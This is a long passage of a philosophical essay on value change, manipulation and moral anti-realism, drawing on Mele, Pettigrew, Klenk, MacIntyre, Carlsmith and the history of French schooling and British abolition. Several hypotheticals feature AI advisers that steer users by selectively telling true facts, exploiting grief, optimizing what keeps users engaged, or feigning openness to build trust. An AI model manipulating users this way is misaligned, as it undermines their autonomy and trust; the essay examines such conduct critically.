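None of this depends on how she feels about her new values, so a manipulator gains nothing by making her like them. Mele also requires only that a bad history be absent; he doesn't require a good one. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of values and can shed any of them at will. If such a being is possible, she may own her values without having done anything to acquire them. That gives some reason to think people can own their values too, even though they began with ones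 they didn't choose.

But Mele's conditions cover only sudden, radical reversals, so they wouldn't apply to an adviser that spent a year cultivating Marta's guilt. He offers them as enough to show that someone isn't responsible, so an influence that doesn't meet them could still be to blame. Implanted attitudes also don't all matter in the same way. Mele's character Phil has always given his time to good causes while believing that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps build a house as usual. Most people would still give him credit for helping.

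### Approval by an idealized self

If Elsa's own judgment isn't good enough, we could try a better version of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. As Pettigrew paraphrases it, a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and none of their irrational habits of thought. A library café that lists its healthiest food first easily passes this test, because diners who want long lives will be glad of the help.

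The answer in Elsa's case depends on what the idealizing removes. If it removes everything the cult did to her, her love of jazz probably goes too, and she objects. If it removes only mistakes in her reasoning, she may know every fact about the cult, reason flawlessly, and still love jazz and be grateful. She can't work out through better reasoning whether her love of jazz is one of the mistakes.

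Even ordinary cases raise this problem. Suppose the government nudges you to pay £200 a month into your pension instead of £140. Whether your idealized self approves depends on how much it cares about your old age, and theorists disagree about how far it is irrational to care less about one's future self. Someone has to settle that dispute before applying the test. Ammann raises a related doubt that a person may have several possible idealized selves.

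Changes in values further complicate the test of whether a person's idealized self would approve of a nudge. Pettigrew imagines a man who prefers not to have children, and whom the government nudges into adopting. He bonds with the child and is delighted, and more evidence or clearer thinking won't change that. His idealized self approves, even though the government pushed him toward a life he didn't want and relied on that life to change his mind. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test may give no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

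Requiring approval both before and after would protect this man, but it fails elsewhere. Pettigrew's next character slightly prefers becoming a parent and will go on preferring it, but parenthood will make him think poorly of both lives. These are the values he gives them:

| | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After staying childless | 120 | 128 |

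He would approve of a nudge toward adoption at both times, but it would leave him with a life he rates at 12 instead of one he rates at 120.

Pettigrew would fix this by averaging a person's values across their life, with weights the person sets within moral limits. If this man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his later self a quarter, parenthood scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, and staying childless scores 120. The nudge toward adoption is therefore illegitimate, which seems right.

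The same method reverses the verdict on the man who didn't want children. He values parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, so with the same weights parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, against 12 for staying childless. Pettigrew accepts that the government may then nudge him. Parenthood would win even if his later self had only slightly more than a thirtieth of the weight. The method therefore favours anyone who can make people love the result intensely enough, as a cult might. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a future self whose values they find abhorrent, but that exception would hardly cover a passion for jazz. He first worked out the method for people making big decisions about their own lives, then extended it to nudges, which leave people free to refuse. To judge a cult, the method would need a separate rule against installing values by force or drugs.

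### The regress

All four criteria rely on somebody's standards, which an earlier influence may have corrupted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the problem for views like Frankfurt's. If manipulation can taint a person's desires, it can equally taint her judgments about them. We would then have to check those judgments against higher ones, and so on without end.

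Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels of desire, so no further question arises. His critics object that a cult can make people decisive. Christman and Mele end the regress by adding conditions on how a person reflects or on what has happened to her. But people have to apply those conditions using standards they got from parents, schools and perhaps the same cult. We can ask outsiders about one small cult, but there might not be many outsiders left if most people talked to similar AI advisers every day.

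The regress is no reason to fix our values now, because it applies to present standards as much as to future ones.

A more hopeful reply is that imperfect tests can be enough if they don't all fail together, just as we can check one clock against another when neither is always right. The four criteria do have somewhat different weaknesses. A later influence can't change what someone actually wanted beforehand, and disclosure exposes methods that work only in secret.

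Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four criteria misses 30% of corrupting changes and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. If a change has to satisfy all four, less than 1% of corrupting changes get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But only 66% of good changes pass (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about a third are rejected, so requiring all four protects people partly by preventing change in general.

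The errors probably aren't independent, either. If we use Thaler and Sunstein's version of the idealized self, three of the criteria depend on the person's judgment after the change. A manipulator who could reliably install approval that survives both disclosure and clear thinking would defeat all three. That would leave only approval beforehand, a test that 30% of corrupting changes would pass. Combining tests therefore helps a good deal against careless or accidental influence, but much less against someone who has studied the tests.

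### How far intuitions about cases can go

Almost everyone who hears about Daniel and Elsa thinks that something went wrong for her and not for him. This is decent evidence that the distinction between endorsed change and corruption is real, and it counts against treating all changes in values alike. The debater who thought any change in what people want for its own sake was almost certainly bad would have to regard Daniel's weeks of listening as a loss. Someone who objects to no change in values could not fault the cult for anything except perhaps its use of drugs.

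The shared verdict could have several explanations. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, observes that philosophers on both sides of the free will debate mostly agree that a manipulated person seems unfree, but disagree about why. Some think free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything we do, and they point to the person's lack of ultimate control over her actions. Many of their opponents point to damage to her mental capacities. Elsa's case doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it differs from Daniel's in many other ways. The cult used drugs and pressure, it had its own purposes, and she had no prior interest in jazz. A working test would need to identify which of these differences matter and how much.

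A skilled manipulator could also supply the features that reassure us about Daniel. Imagine an AI adviser that mentions jazz now and then until its user grows curious. It waits for him to ask for more and reminds him every week that he can stop, but it chooses each recording by predicting what will keep people like him from stopping. Like Daniel, the user has an inkling, makes an effort and can stop. To know whether he is more like Daniel or Elsa, we would have to know how the adviser made its choices and what it left out, and the user can't see either.

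## Philosophical accounts of manipulation and whether they need moral realism

Suppose Marta's adviser never tells her anything false. Its goal is to convince her that keeping a dairy herd is wrong, and each evening it tells her the true statement that it predicts will move her furthest toward that conclusion. On the night her daughter leaves for university, it tells her that cows call for their calves after a farmer separates them. It never mentions that a farmer in the next valley leaves calves with their mothers for months and still makes a living, because Marta would probably copy him instead of selling her herd. She checks what the adviser tells her, finds it is all true, argues with it for weeks, and finally concedes.

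The adviser used no lies or threats, but something still seems wrong with how it won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of what makes an influence manipulative from that of what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. A moral realist and an anti-realist might agree on the first question and still disagree on the second. Philosophers have answered the first in several ways, and Marta's adviser counts as manipulative under some of those answers but not others.

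### What makes an influence manipulative

One common account is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this leaves out most of what people call manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it first. Cass Sunstein's looser condition, as Klenk reports it in *(Online) Manipulation*, is that an influence is manipulative insofar as it doesn't "sufficiently engage" someone's ability to reflect and deliberate. This seems to count too many things as manipulation. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new and work entirely on their feelings, and a suit worn to an interview is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, but neither is obviously manipulative.

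The adviser gives Marta plenty to reflect on, and she does reflect. It therefore passes Sunstein's test unless "sufficiently" means that she must have a fair selection of facts. Klenk objects that Sunstein relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence, and we would need that theory to decide this case.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. By this definition the adviser is clearly manipulative. Marta knows every fact it told her, but she doesn't know why it told her about the calves on that particular night, and she has no easy way to find out.

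Some manipulation happens in full view, however. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, openly hoping that she will relapse and lose the promotion. Eventually she does. Susser and colleagues suspect that most overt tempters are trying to hide their strategy and failing. They also argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. But the rival in Gorin's example wasn't trying to hide his strategy, and the woman relapsed even though she knew what he was doing.

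Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, whether a schemer has manipulated someone depends partly on whether the victim notices. Governments might then find it easier to tell the public to be more alert than to restrain the schemers. By this definition, a notice on Marta's screen explaining how the adviser picks its statements would end the manipulation, even if the statements still influenced her just as much.

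Other philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. This kind of manipulation attaches a penalty to refusal, though not one so severe that no reasonable person would refuse. Pressure can't be the only form of manipulation, because Shakespeare's Iago ruins Othello by deceiving him, without pressing him to do anything. Most philosophers who discuss pressure accept that there are other forms. The adviser doesn't penalize disagreement, so it isn't manipulative in this sense, but it would be if it turned cold whenever Marta defended the farm.

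Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This explains Iago's manipulation of Othello well, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone until her parents give in, since the parents may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. To cover such cases, Noggle added another kind of mistake in 2025, acting against one's own better judgment, as the worn-down parents do.

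Marta's beliefs are still true, but the adviser has her thinking constantly about the calves and never about the farm in the next valley. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the calves and the farm each matter. In Noggle's 1996 account, manipulators try to produce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Jason Hanna asks instead whether the state really is faulty. If the adviser's designers sincerely think that nothing else matters next to the calves' distress, they aren't manipulating Marta by Noggle's standard. They may be by Hanna's, but we would have to know how much the calves' distress matters to be sure.

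On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do if it works. But Klenk's definition also covers a parent who gets a toddler into a coat by singing instead of explaining about the cold. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" without implying that anything is wrong, but the example is a counterexample for anyone who uses the word as a criticism.

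Carelessness nearly explains what is troubling about the adviser, which would have told Marta something irrelevant if that had worked better. But with a small design change, the adviser would avoid meeting Klenk's definition. Suppose the designers allow it to use only statements that give Marta a real reason to sell, and it picks the most effective of these. It now takes care to reveal reasons for selling, which is all the definition requires, but it still hides the farm in the next valley. To cover this case, the definition would have to require care to reveal reasons on both sides.

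Massimo Renzo's account deals with it better. He thinks manipulators interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and that they do this by exploiting her ability to reason rather than disabling it. On this account, the adviser can still have manipulated Marta even though she thought honestly for weeks, because it was relying on her to do so.

Several of these accounts require an intention to manipulate, which an AI system may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever gets more people to buy or to stay. It might settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could drop the requirement of intention, deny that software manipulates, say that it does so in a looser sense, or blame the carelessness of the system or its designer. Blaming carelessness fits Wei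 Dai's worry that a helpful AI might corrupt values by accident. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely even among people with no bad intentions.

### The charge against anti-realists

None of these definitions mentions moral facts. But most contrast manipulation with something better, usually giving reasons. Critics of anti-realism doubt that, if it is true, anything better is available when people argue about morality itself.

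Their main target is emotivism, the view that moral judgments express the speaker's attitudes and serve to influence other people's. In his 1937 paper *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, Stevenson imagines two people arguing about whether it would be good to pay a dole to the unemployed. They could agree on every consequence and still disagree, because one is sympathetic and the other cold. In that case, no rational method will settle the matter, but the sympathetic one can describe the suffering of the poor so movingly that the other comes to feel for them too.

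Stevenson expected readers to object that they wanted truth, not mere influence. *That Simple, Indefinable, Nonnatural Property Good* (1982) quotes his reply that he didn't understand what this truth was supposed to be about. His fellow emotivist A. J. Ayer thought that people could argue about facts and logic but not about pure questions of value. Mahon's *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* quotes Ayer as saying that when an opponent accepts all the facts but has had a different moral "conditioning," "we finally resort to mere abuse."

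Stevenson's sympathetic speaker acts uncomfortably like Marta's adviser. Alasdair MacIntyre thought this resemblance followed from emotivism itself. In *After Virtue* (1981), he charged that emotivism leaves no "genuine distinction" between manipulating people and dealing with them in other ways, a claim that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* treats as central to his case. He argues that to persuade you with reasons, I need a standard that we both accept and that doesn't come from my own wishes. If moral judgments only express preferences, there is no such standard. I can then only work on your feelings until you want what I want, and whichever method I choose, I am using you for my own ends.

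MacIntyre also argues that "That is bad" appeals to an impersonal standard, unlike "I disapprove of this; do so as well." If emotivism is true, moral language seems to have an authority that it lacks, which would make it very useful to manipulators.

Believing in moral facts doesn't keep people from manipulating each other. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness is a real property that people can perceive, and his friends in the Bloomsbury group argued on that basis about what was good. One of them, the economist John Maynard Keynes, recalled that whoever sounded most certain won these arguments, and that Moore's gasps of disbelief were very effective. MacIntyre uses the story to show that these people were only expressing their feelings. It shows equally well that moral realists can browbeat each other without feeling that they are doing anything wrong.

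C. S. Lewis made a related charge in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines at length. Lewis describes a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes such a death really deserves admiration, he is initiating his son into a truth that binds them both, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. If he only finds it useful for sons to think so, he is conditioning the boy, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis's larger fear was that one generation would become able to condition all later ones.

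Lewis's example doesn't separate the father's sincerity from the truth of what he teaches. Wilfred Owen, who fought in the First World War, called the same Latin line "the old Lie". If Owen was right, the sincere father is passing on a falsehood, but he still isn't treating his son like poultry. The two fathers differ in whether they hold the value they are teaching, and an anti-realist father can hold it too.

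Carlsmith, whose best guess is that anti-realism is true, rejects Lewis's claim that without objective values all shaping of other people's values is tyranny. But he concedes that Lewis has found a serious difficulty, which is that anti-realism doesn't obviously explain how moral argument differs from conditioning. He imagines an agent that cares only about paperclips. We can help it see what that value implies. But if we persuade it to value happiness instead, we seem only to be making its mind more like ours, since under anti-realism there is no moral truth for us to seek together.

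### How anti-realists can reply

Even if there are no moral truths, ways of changing someone's mind differ greatly, and anti-realists can try to use those differences to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

Antirealists can start with the person's own standards. Marta wants to treat her cows well and also to keep her grandparents' farm if she decently can. The farm in the next valley is therefore important by her own standards, and the adviser hid it from her. This judgment requires facts about Marta but no moral facts. The same test can apply to her feelings, since we can ask whether she would think her guilt out of proportion if she saw how the adviser had produced it. But this reply works best when persuasion draws out what people already care about, and less well when someone acquires a new value that their old ones gave them no reason to adopt.

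Factual honesty is another standard that doesn't depend on metaethics, because whether cows call for their calves is a question of fact. Stevenson himself thought that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, and that evidence could settle those. But the adviser example shows that avoiding lies isn't enough. An honest adviser must also mention what the listener would want to know, and deciding what that is brings us back to her standards.

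Part of the difference is openness about the method. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent to an influence, understand what they are getting into and remain free to leave. He also thinks the means matter. He is happy for others to try to win him over with thought experiments, but not for them to adjust his neurons directly, as engineers adjust an AI system in training. Marta's adviser does badly by these standards. If it had admitted that it brought up the calves that night because she was missing her daughter, she would probably have told it to stop. But the man who tempted his colleague to drink was completely open, so openness can't explain the whole difference.

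Another reply depends on whether the influencer is also open to persuasion. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept or emotions the persuader doesn't share. We can add that persuaders should be open to changing their own minds. Stevenson's two speakers could meet these conditions. If the sympathetic one really feels pity, and listens when the other describes what the dole might do to people's pride, each risks ending up with the other's view. This makes it hard to say that either is simply using the other. The adviser takes no such risk, because nothing Marta says can change its goal.

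This condition also has exceptions. A teacher who tells a class that torture is wrong needn't be ready to give up the view. And an AI system could learn to concede small points because people trust those who do.

The expressivist Simon Blackburn offers a more general reply. Like emotivists, expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, but Blackburn argues that people can still properly call those judgments true or false. He would agree that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever we thought about it, but he thinks this is itself a moral judgment, which expresses a refusal to let the wrongness of cruelty depend on our approval. Similarly, someone who objects to how the adviser treated Marta can keep objecting even if she and everyone else end up pleased. Blackburn thinks that caring about the differences between the adviser and an honest friend is enough to tell them apart, without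 the standard outside all our attitudes that MacIntyre assumes we need.

R. M. Hare had already tried to combine anti-realism with a defence of moral reasoning in 1952. According to the New World Encyclopedia, he wanted to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. For Hare, a moral judgment is a kind of instruction that the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in the same position. So I can ask whether you would accept your own judgment if you were the one out of work. You might lose the argument because you are inconsistent, even though I haven't shown you a moral fact.

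Blackburn's reply establishes that anti-realists can object to manipulation, but it doesn't settle which kinds of influence they should object to, or give them a sure way to convince people who don't mind manipulating others. Suppose the adviser's designers see nothing wrong with manipulation. A realist will say that they have missed a moral fact, but if they accept every other fact in the case, the realist may have no better way of changing their minds than an anti-realist has.

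### People whose values are still unformed

These replies are all easier to apply to Marta than to a small child. Ida is four, and her parents are teaching her to share. They can't check whether sharing fits her own standards, because she hardly has any on the subject. Carlsmith imagines a parent worrying that their child is secretly a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise these lessons on reflection. He thinks there is probably no fact of the matter, since a child this young is partly unformed. Waiting for Ida to develop standards wouldn't help, because her playmates or a tablet would shape them in the meantime.

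Honesty rules out telling Ida that a monster carries off selfish children. But her parents could be truthful whether they taught her to be generous or to look after herself.

As for openness, Ida couldn't follow an explanation of her parents' methods. They could use only methods they would be willing to describe to her when she is twenty, which would discourage them from using bribery or fear. But by then their lessons will have shaped what she thinks of those methods. The same problem affects any approval given after a change in values.

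Willingness to be moved holds up better, because it depends on the parents and not on what Ida already values. At six, she may ask why the family eats pigs if hurting animals is wrong. Her parents can laugh this off, or they can treat it as an argument they might lose. If they do the second often enough, she gradually gains a say in the family's values, including the ones they are teaching her. Blackburn's reply also still works, since adults can care about how others treat a child whose values are still forming. But adults who disagree about how such a child should be treated will disagree about which upbringings count as manipulative.

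Realism only partly helps with Ida's case. If sharing really is good, her parents are leading her toward the truth, but that would not entitle them to drug her into generosity. Carlsmith makes the same point about adults, arguing that even if there were true values, it would be wrong to brainwash everyone into holding them. So realists also need to say which methods of influence are acceptable, and they can use most of the same criteria as anti-realists.

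Carlsmith thinks that adults remain partly unformed, and that friends, lovers and artists keep shaping them. Where Marta's values are still unsettled, as they may be about animals, her own standards are little help in judging the adviser. We then have to judge it mainly by its conduct, including how it chooses what to say and whether anything she says could change its aim.

### Which accounts depend on moral facts

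The table shows how each account fares if there are no moral facts.

| Account | What decides whether an influence is manipulative | If there are no moral facts |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Whether the person could easily notice it | Unaffected |
| Pressure | Whether refusing carries a cost | Unaffected |
| Sunstein | Whether it engages reflection sufficiently | Works if the person's own standards settle what is sufficient |
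| Noggle (1996) | Whether the influencer thinks the resulting state faulty | Unaffected |
| Hanna | Whether the resulting state really is faulty | Works for factual beliefs, but not for moral feelings such as guilt |
| Klenk and Gorin | Whether the influencer cares about revealing or tracking reasons | Works for reasons based on what the person already values |

Hanna's version is weakened the most if moral realism is false. To say that the adviser made Marta feel too guilty, we would have to know how much guilt her treatment of the cows really deserved. An anti-realist can answer that only by relying on some set of attitudes, perhaps Marta's or their own.

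Klenk's account runs into trouble when combined with the view, common among anti-realists, that all of a person's reasons come from what they already care about. On that view, the agent that loves only paperclips has no reason to value happiness for its own sake, so no method could reveal one. Someone who knows this and tries to change its mind anyway must be disregarding reasons, and so is manipulating it, however gentle and open they are. In this one combination, MacIntyre is right that the distinction disappears, at least for arguments about people's deepest values. Klenk could accept this, since he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But an anti-realist would then need to separate the acceptable cases from the rest by openness, consent or willingness to be moved.

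Anti-realists can therefore object to manipulation for many of the same reasons as realists. They have less to say about a disagreement that remains when nobody has manipulated anyone. Suppose two honest, open advisers who are willing to change their own minds talk with two people who have no settled views about animals, and the two people reach opposite conclusions. Realists can say that at least one of the two has missed the truth, while anti-realists can call one of them wrong only by relying on their own values.

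Anti-realists can tell persuasion from conditioning in many cases, so they can reject an adviser like Marta's and still listen to an honest one. If they never could, they would have a strong reason to commit to their values early, because every argument that changed their deepest values would look like an attack on them.

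## The historical record: how present values were formed

Marta's love of the farm has a history too. When she was seven, her grandfather told her that a family without land is nothing, and the dairy industry hung posters in her school about farmers feeding the nation. Nobody asked whether she wanted to care about the farm. If she vows in January to protect her values from the adviser, she also preserves the influence her grandfather and the dairy industry had on them.

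Conquest, advertising, competition for status, schooling and evolution have all shaped what people now value, and few people chose these influences or even noticed them. This history is the basis for the no-pristine-baseline objection to committing to values early. If unchosen outside influence is enough to corrupt values, present values are already corrupt, and there is little reason to preserve them. Otherwise, anyone who favours early commitment has to explain why AI's influence would be worse.

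One participant in an online discussion of value change gave two examples: leaders who want power stir up jingoism, and employers teach people to want professional success beyond any money or enjoyment it brings. Both are plausible, but economists and historians have better evidence about some other cases.

### Schooling and national loyalty

In 1794 an official report estimated that only 3 million of France's 29 million people could speak French. François Guizot later set out to change this through schools as minister of public instruction. His law of 1833 required municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants to provide a school for boys. It also introduced lessons in French and national history, state-approved textbooks, and inspectors who sat in on classes. Guizot wrote that teaching French would spread "the spirit and unity of nationality everywhere".

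*French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) uses the cut-off at 500 inhabitants as a natural experiment, comparing municipalities just above it with similar ones just below. In a survey of everyday speech from around 1900, local speech differed from standard French by about 20% less where the law had applied. Those places also produced more Resistance heroes and fewer Nazi collaborators in the Second World War, and in 1969 they voted more heavily against moving power from Paris to the regions.

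The language estimates rest on only 60 to 141 municipalities near the cut-off, and birthplaces and votes are indirect evidence of what people cared about. In the abstract of a newer version, *The Making of France* (2026), Blanc and Kubo still credit schooling with spreading French but don't mention the Resistance or the referendum. The evidence that the schools changed people's language is therefore stronger than the evidence that they changed what people cared about.

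Even if they did both, this may not have been value corruption. The law didn't make attendance compulsory, and it had more effect where the number of pupils grew fastest, so many families apparently wanted what the schools offered. A farmer in Gascony might have fully understood Guizot's plan and still sent his son to school, because French would help the boy find work. But the farmer would have agreed to language lessons, and perhaps not to his son becoming more willing to die for France.

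In *Education or Indoctrination?*, Paglayan argues that when violence threatens their survival, states turn to mass schooling to teach obedience. *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of her book in Education Next, asks whether some mass protests are illegitimate because they attack rules that everyone needs. The question is fair, because a child who learns not to settle disputes by force may have learned something worthwhile, even if the government taught it for its own safety.

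Governments' attempts to shape values can also fail. In slides published by VoxEU (2023), the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka notes that language and cultural policies in schools sometimes have no effect and sometimes backfire, because parents who resent them put more effort into teaching their own culture at home.

### The standards people use to judge their values

The ways of reasoning that people might use to sort good inherited values from bad ones also have a history. Wei Dai suggests that today's norms of inquiry came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to compete in living standards.

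Dai made this suggestion in an online exchange, without supporting historical research. If he is right, it matters more for moral reasoning than for factual reasoning. A society that reasons badly about metals or crops tends to lose wars and go hungry, so competition gives people some reason to trust the methods of factual inquiry that survived it. But a society can win wars while being badly wrong about how to treat the people it defeats. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, also doubts that expert deliberation did much to change values in the past. If so, few of the values people now hold have been tested by careful argument.

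Evolution shaped human values, and Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use a story about a pill to explain why that might be a problem. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Baobabs might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have any reason to think so. People who make evolutionary debunking arguments think natural selection worked like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true.

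Some of these arguments apply to every moral value, while others apply only to a few, such as our taste for retribution or our preference for our own species. Dale and Saad consider the broadest arguments arguably the least plausible, since rejecting such an argument may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs at once. The narrower arguments are still a problem for early commitment. If people favour their own species only because their ancestors lived in rival groups, a commitment to put human interests first would make that bias permanent.

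Dale and Saad argue that anti-realism only partly protects moral beliefs from debunking. If people make moral rules as they make rules of etiquette, showing that a rule could have been different doesn't refute it. But suppose that moral facts are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and that someone thinks wasting food is always wrong. If reflecting on how evolution produced this belief would lead people to drop it, those evolutionary facts are evidence against it.

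Dale and Saad apply the argument to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. Developers who train a system to follow human preferences may build in values that people should give up. If they exclude debunking arguments from its training, a capable system may come across them later and change its values while people are relying on it. It might conclude that someone hid the arguments because they were good. But a system trained to accept every such argument could lose values worth keeping, such as special concern for friends and family. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does.

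### What a commitment in 1750 would have fixed

If Britain's leaders had worried about new influences in 1750 and bound the empire to their values, they would almost certainly have protected slavery. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that political elites in Western Europe and the Americas weren't debating the future of slavery before the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Enslaved people had always resisted slavery, but they would have had no say in the commitment.

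The effect of a commitment to values would have depended largely on its wording. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that people could already see that treating a human being as a thing was wrong, but tolerated it much as people now tolerate eating meat. A commitment to that general principle might have left room for abolition or even hastened it. But a commitment that also fixed how much property and imperial trade mattered relative to the principle would have blocked abolition. Leaders who profited from slavery would probably have written the second kind.

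Even 1833, when Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies, would have been too early to commit to values. According to Brown, nearly all the European opponents of slavery still believed in racial inferiority in some form, and none of them wanted freed people to be fully equal. The nineteenth-century campaign for women's rights, which learned a great deal from the antislavery movement, had hardly begun. People who committed to their values in 1833 would have fixed these views along with their opposition to slavery.

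### Whether abolition had to happen

If economic change was bound to end slavery, people today might expect their own worst errors to correct themselves in time. The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation for abolition in 1944. He argued that the slave colonies had become a burden on British capitalism and concluded that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). But research in the 1970s found that the Atlantic slave economy was still lucrative well into the nineteenth century, as Wyman-McCarthy (2023) notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

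Brown puts more weight on the American Revolution. Britons and Americans began blaming each other for slavery, which made a political issue of something they had found convenient to ignore. Quakers, evangelicals and others then found that opposing it also helped their other causes. In Brown's view, the least likely step was that a movement formed at all. Once it existed, some law against slavery or the slave trade became far more likely. Britain then used its diplomatic and military power to make other countries follow, so a value that almost everyone now accepts spread partly under threat. Brown thinks no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, although Haiti, where enslaved people freed themselves by revolution, looks like an exception.

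In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) find a larger role for industry. They collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and found that parishes sent more petitions as they industrialized. In the votes of 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to favour low compensation for slave owners and better terms for the people being freed. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had ties to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But industrialists also spoke more about harm and fairness than other members, even in debates unrelated to slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialization gave power to a group that had little to lose from abolition and already held values that favoured it.

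That helps explain why the movement won so much support once it existed. It doesn't show that a movement would have arisen without the Quakers or the American war, or that a rising industrial class must always care about strangers.

Persuasion was only part of what ended slavery. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes Will MacAskill for crediting moral change and neglecting revolution, war and the compensation paid to slave owners. To the extent that force and money ended slavery, a commitment that only protected people's values from persuasion wouldn't have preserved slavery.

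No experiment can settle the dispute, and Brown has described his own position in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes which led to abolition were "very unlikely", but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that abolition wasn't inevitable, and denies that he is calling it unlikely or highly contingent. Even the weaker claim counts against committing to values in 1750, because if abolition could have failed, the commitment might have ended the best chance of it.

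People who favour early commitment can also appeal to contingency. If opposition to slavery might never have arisen, it might also disappear, so perhaps people should commit to it while nearly everyone agrees. This argument is good in the case of slavery, but a commitment to all present values would also preserve any wrongs that people now accept as easily as Britons accepted slavery in 1750, and people may not recognise those wrongs.

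### Replies to the objection

Present values can be flawed, and partly the product of manipulation, and still be better than what would replace them, so further manipulation can do harm. The posters in Marta's school don't give the adviser the right to exploit her guilt. Mathematical models that penalize changes in preferences also need a baseline, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Still, Marta can protect herself from the adviser without promising never to change her values.

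Flaws in present values also leave more to gain from waiting. In the invented example with weak protection, committing was worth 1 and waiting 0.96. If the chance of improvement were 50% instead of 40%, with the chance of corruption still at 30%, waiting would be worth 0.06 + 0.75 + 0.20 = 1.01. But people won't necessarily correct those flaws, so the objection alone can't justify raising the chance of improvement to 50%.

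Another reply is that a value's origin doesn't settle whether people should keep it. Someone who learns about the pill can look up where baobabs grow. Likewise, people who learn that British warships helped spread the rejection of slavery can still find good reasons to reject it, including what enslaved people said and risked to be free. National loyalty is harder to check this way, because someone's main reason for loving France more than other countries may be that they grew up French. But if this reply is right, a doubtful origin doesn't condemn every value that people pick up from an AI system either. We would have to judge those values one at a time, and a general commitment to present values rules that out.

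The most important difference between past influences and AI may be how concentrated and precise AI's influence could become. Guizot had textbooks and inspectors, but many priests in Breton-speaking Morbihan didn't want children to learn French, and parents could keep their children at home. No teacher could test a thousand versions of a lesson on a thousand pupils and use the best one the next morning, but an AI adviser with millions of users could do something like this. People can compare influences that conflict, but this would be much harder if one company's system advised nearly everyone.

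This reply explains how AI could be a worse influence than any before it, but the argument depends on a forecast about how many systems people will use and whether those systems will influence them in different directions. It is also a better argument for keeping influences varied than for early commitment. If everyone had to commit to the same values, there would be fewer dissenters like the Quakers, who turned against slaveholding before most of their neighbours.

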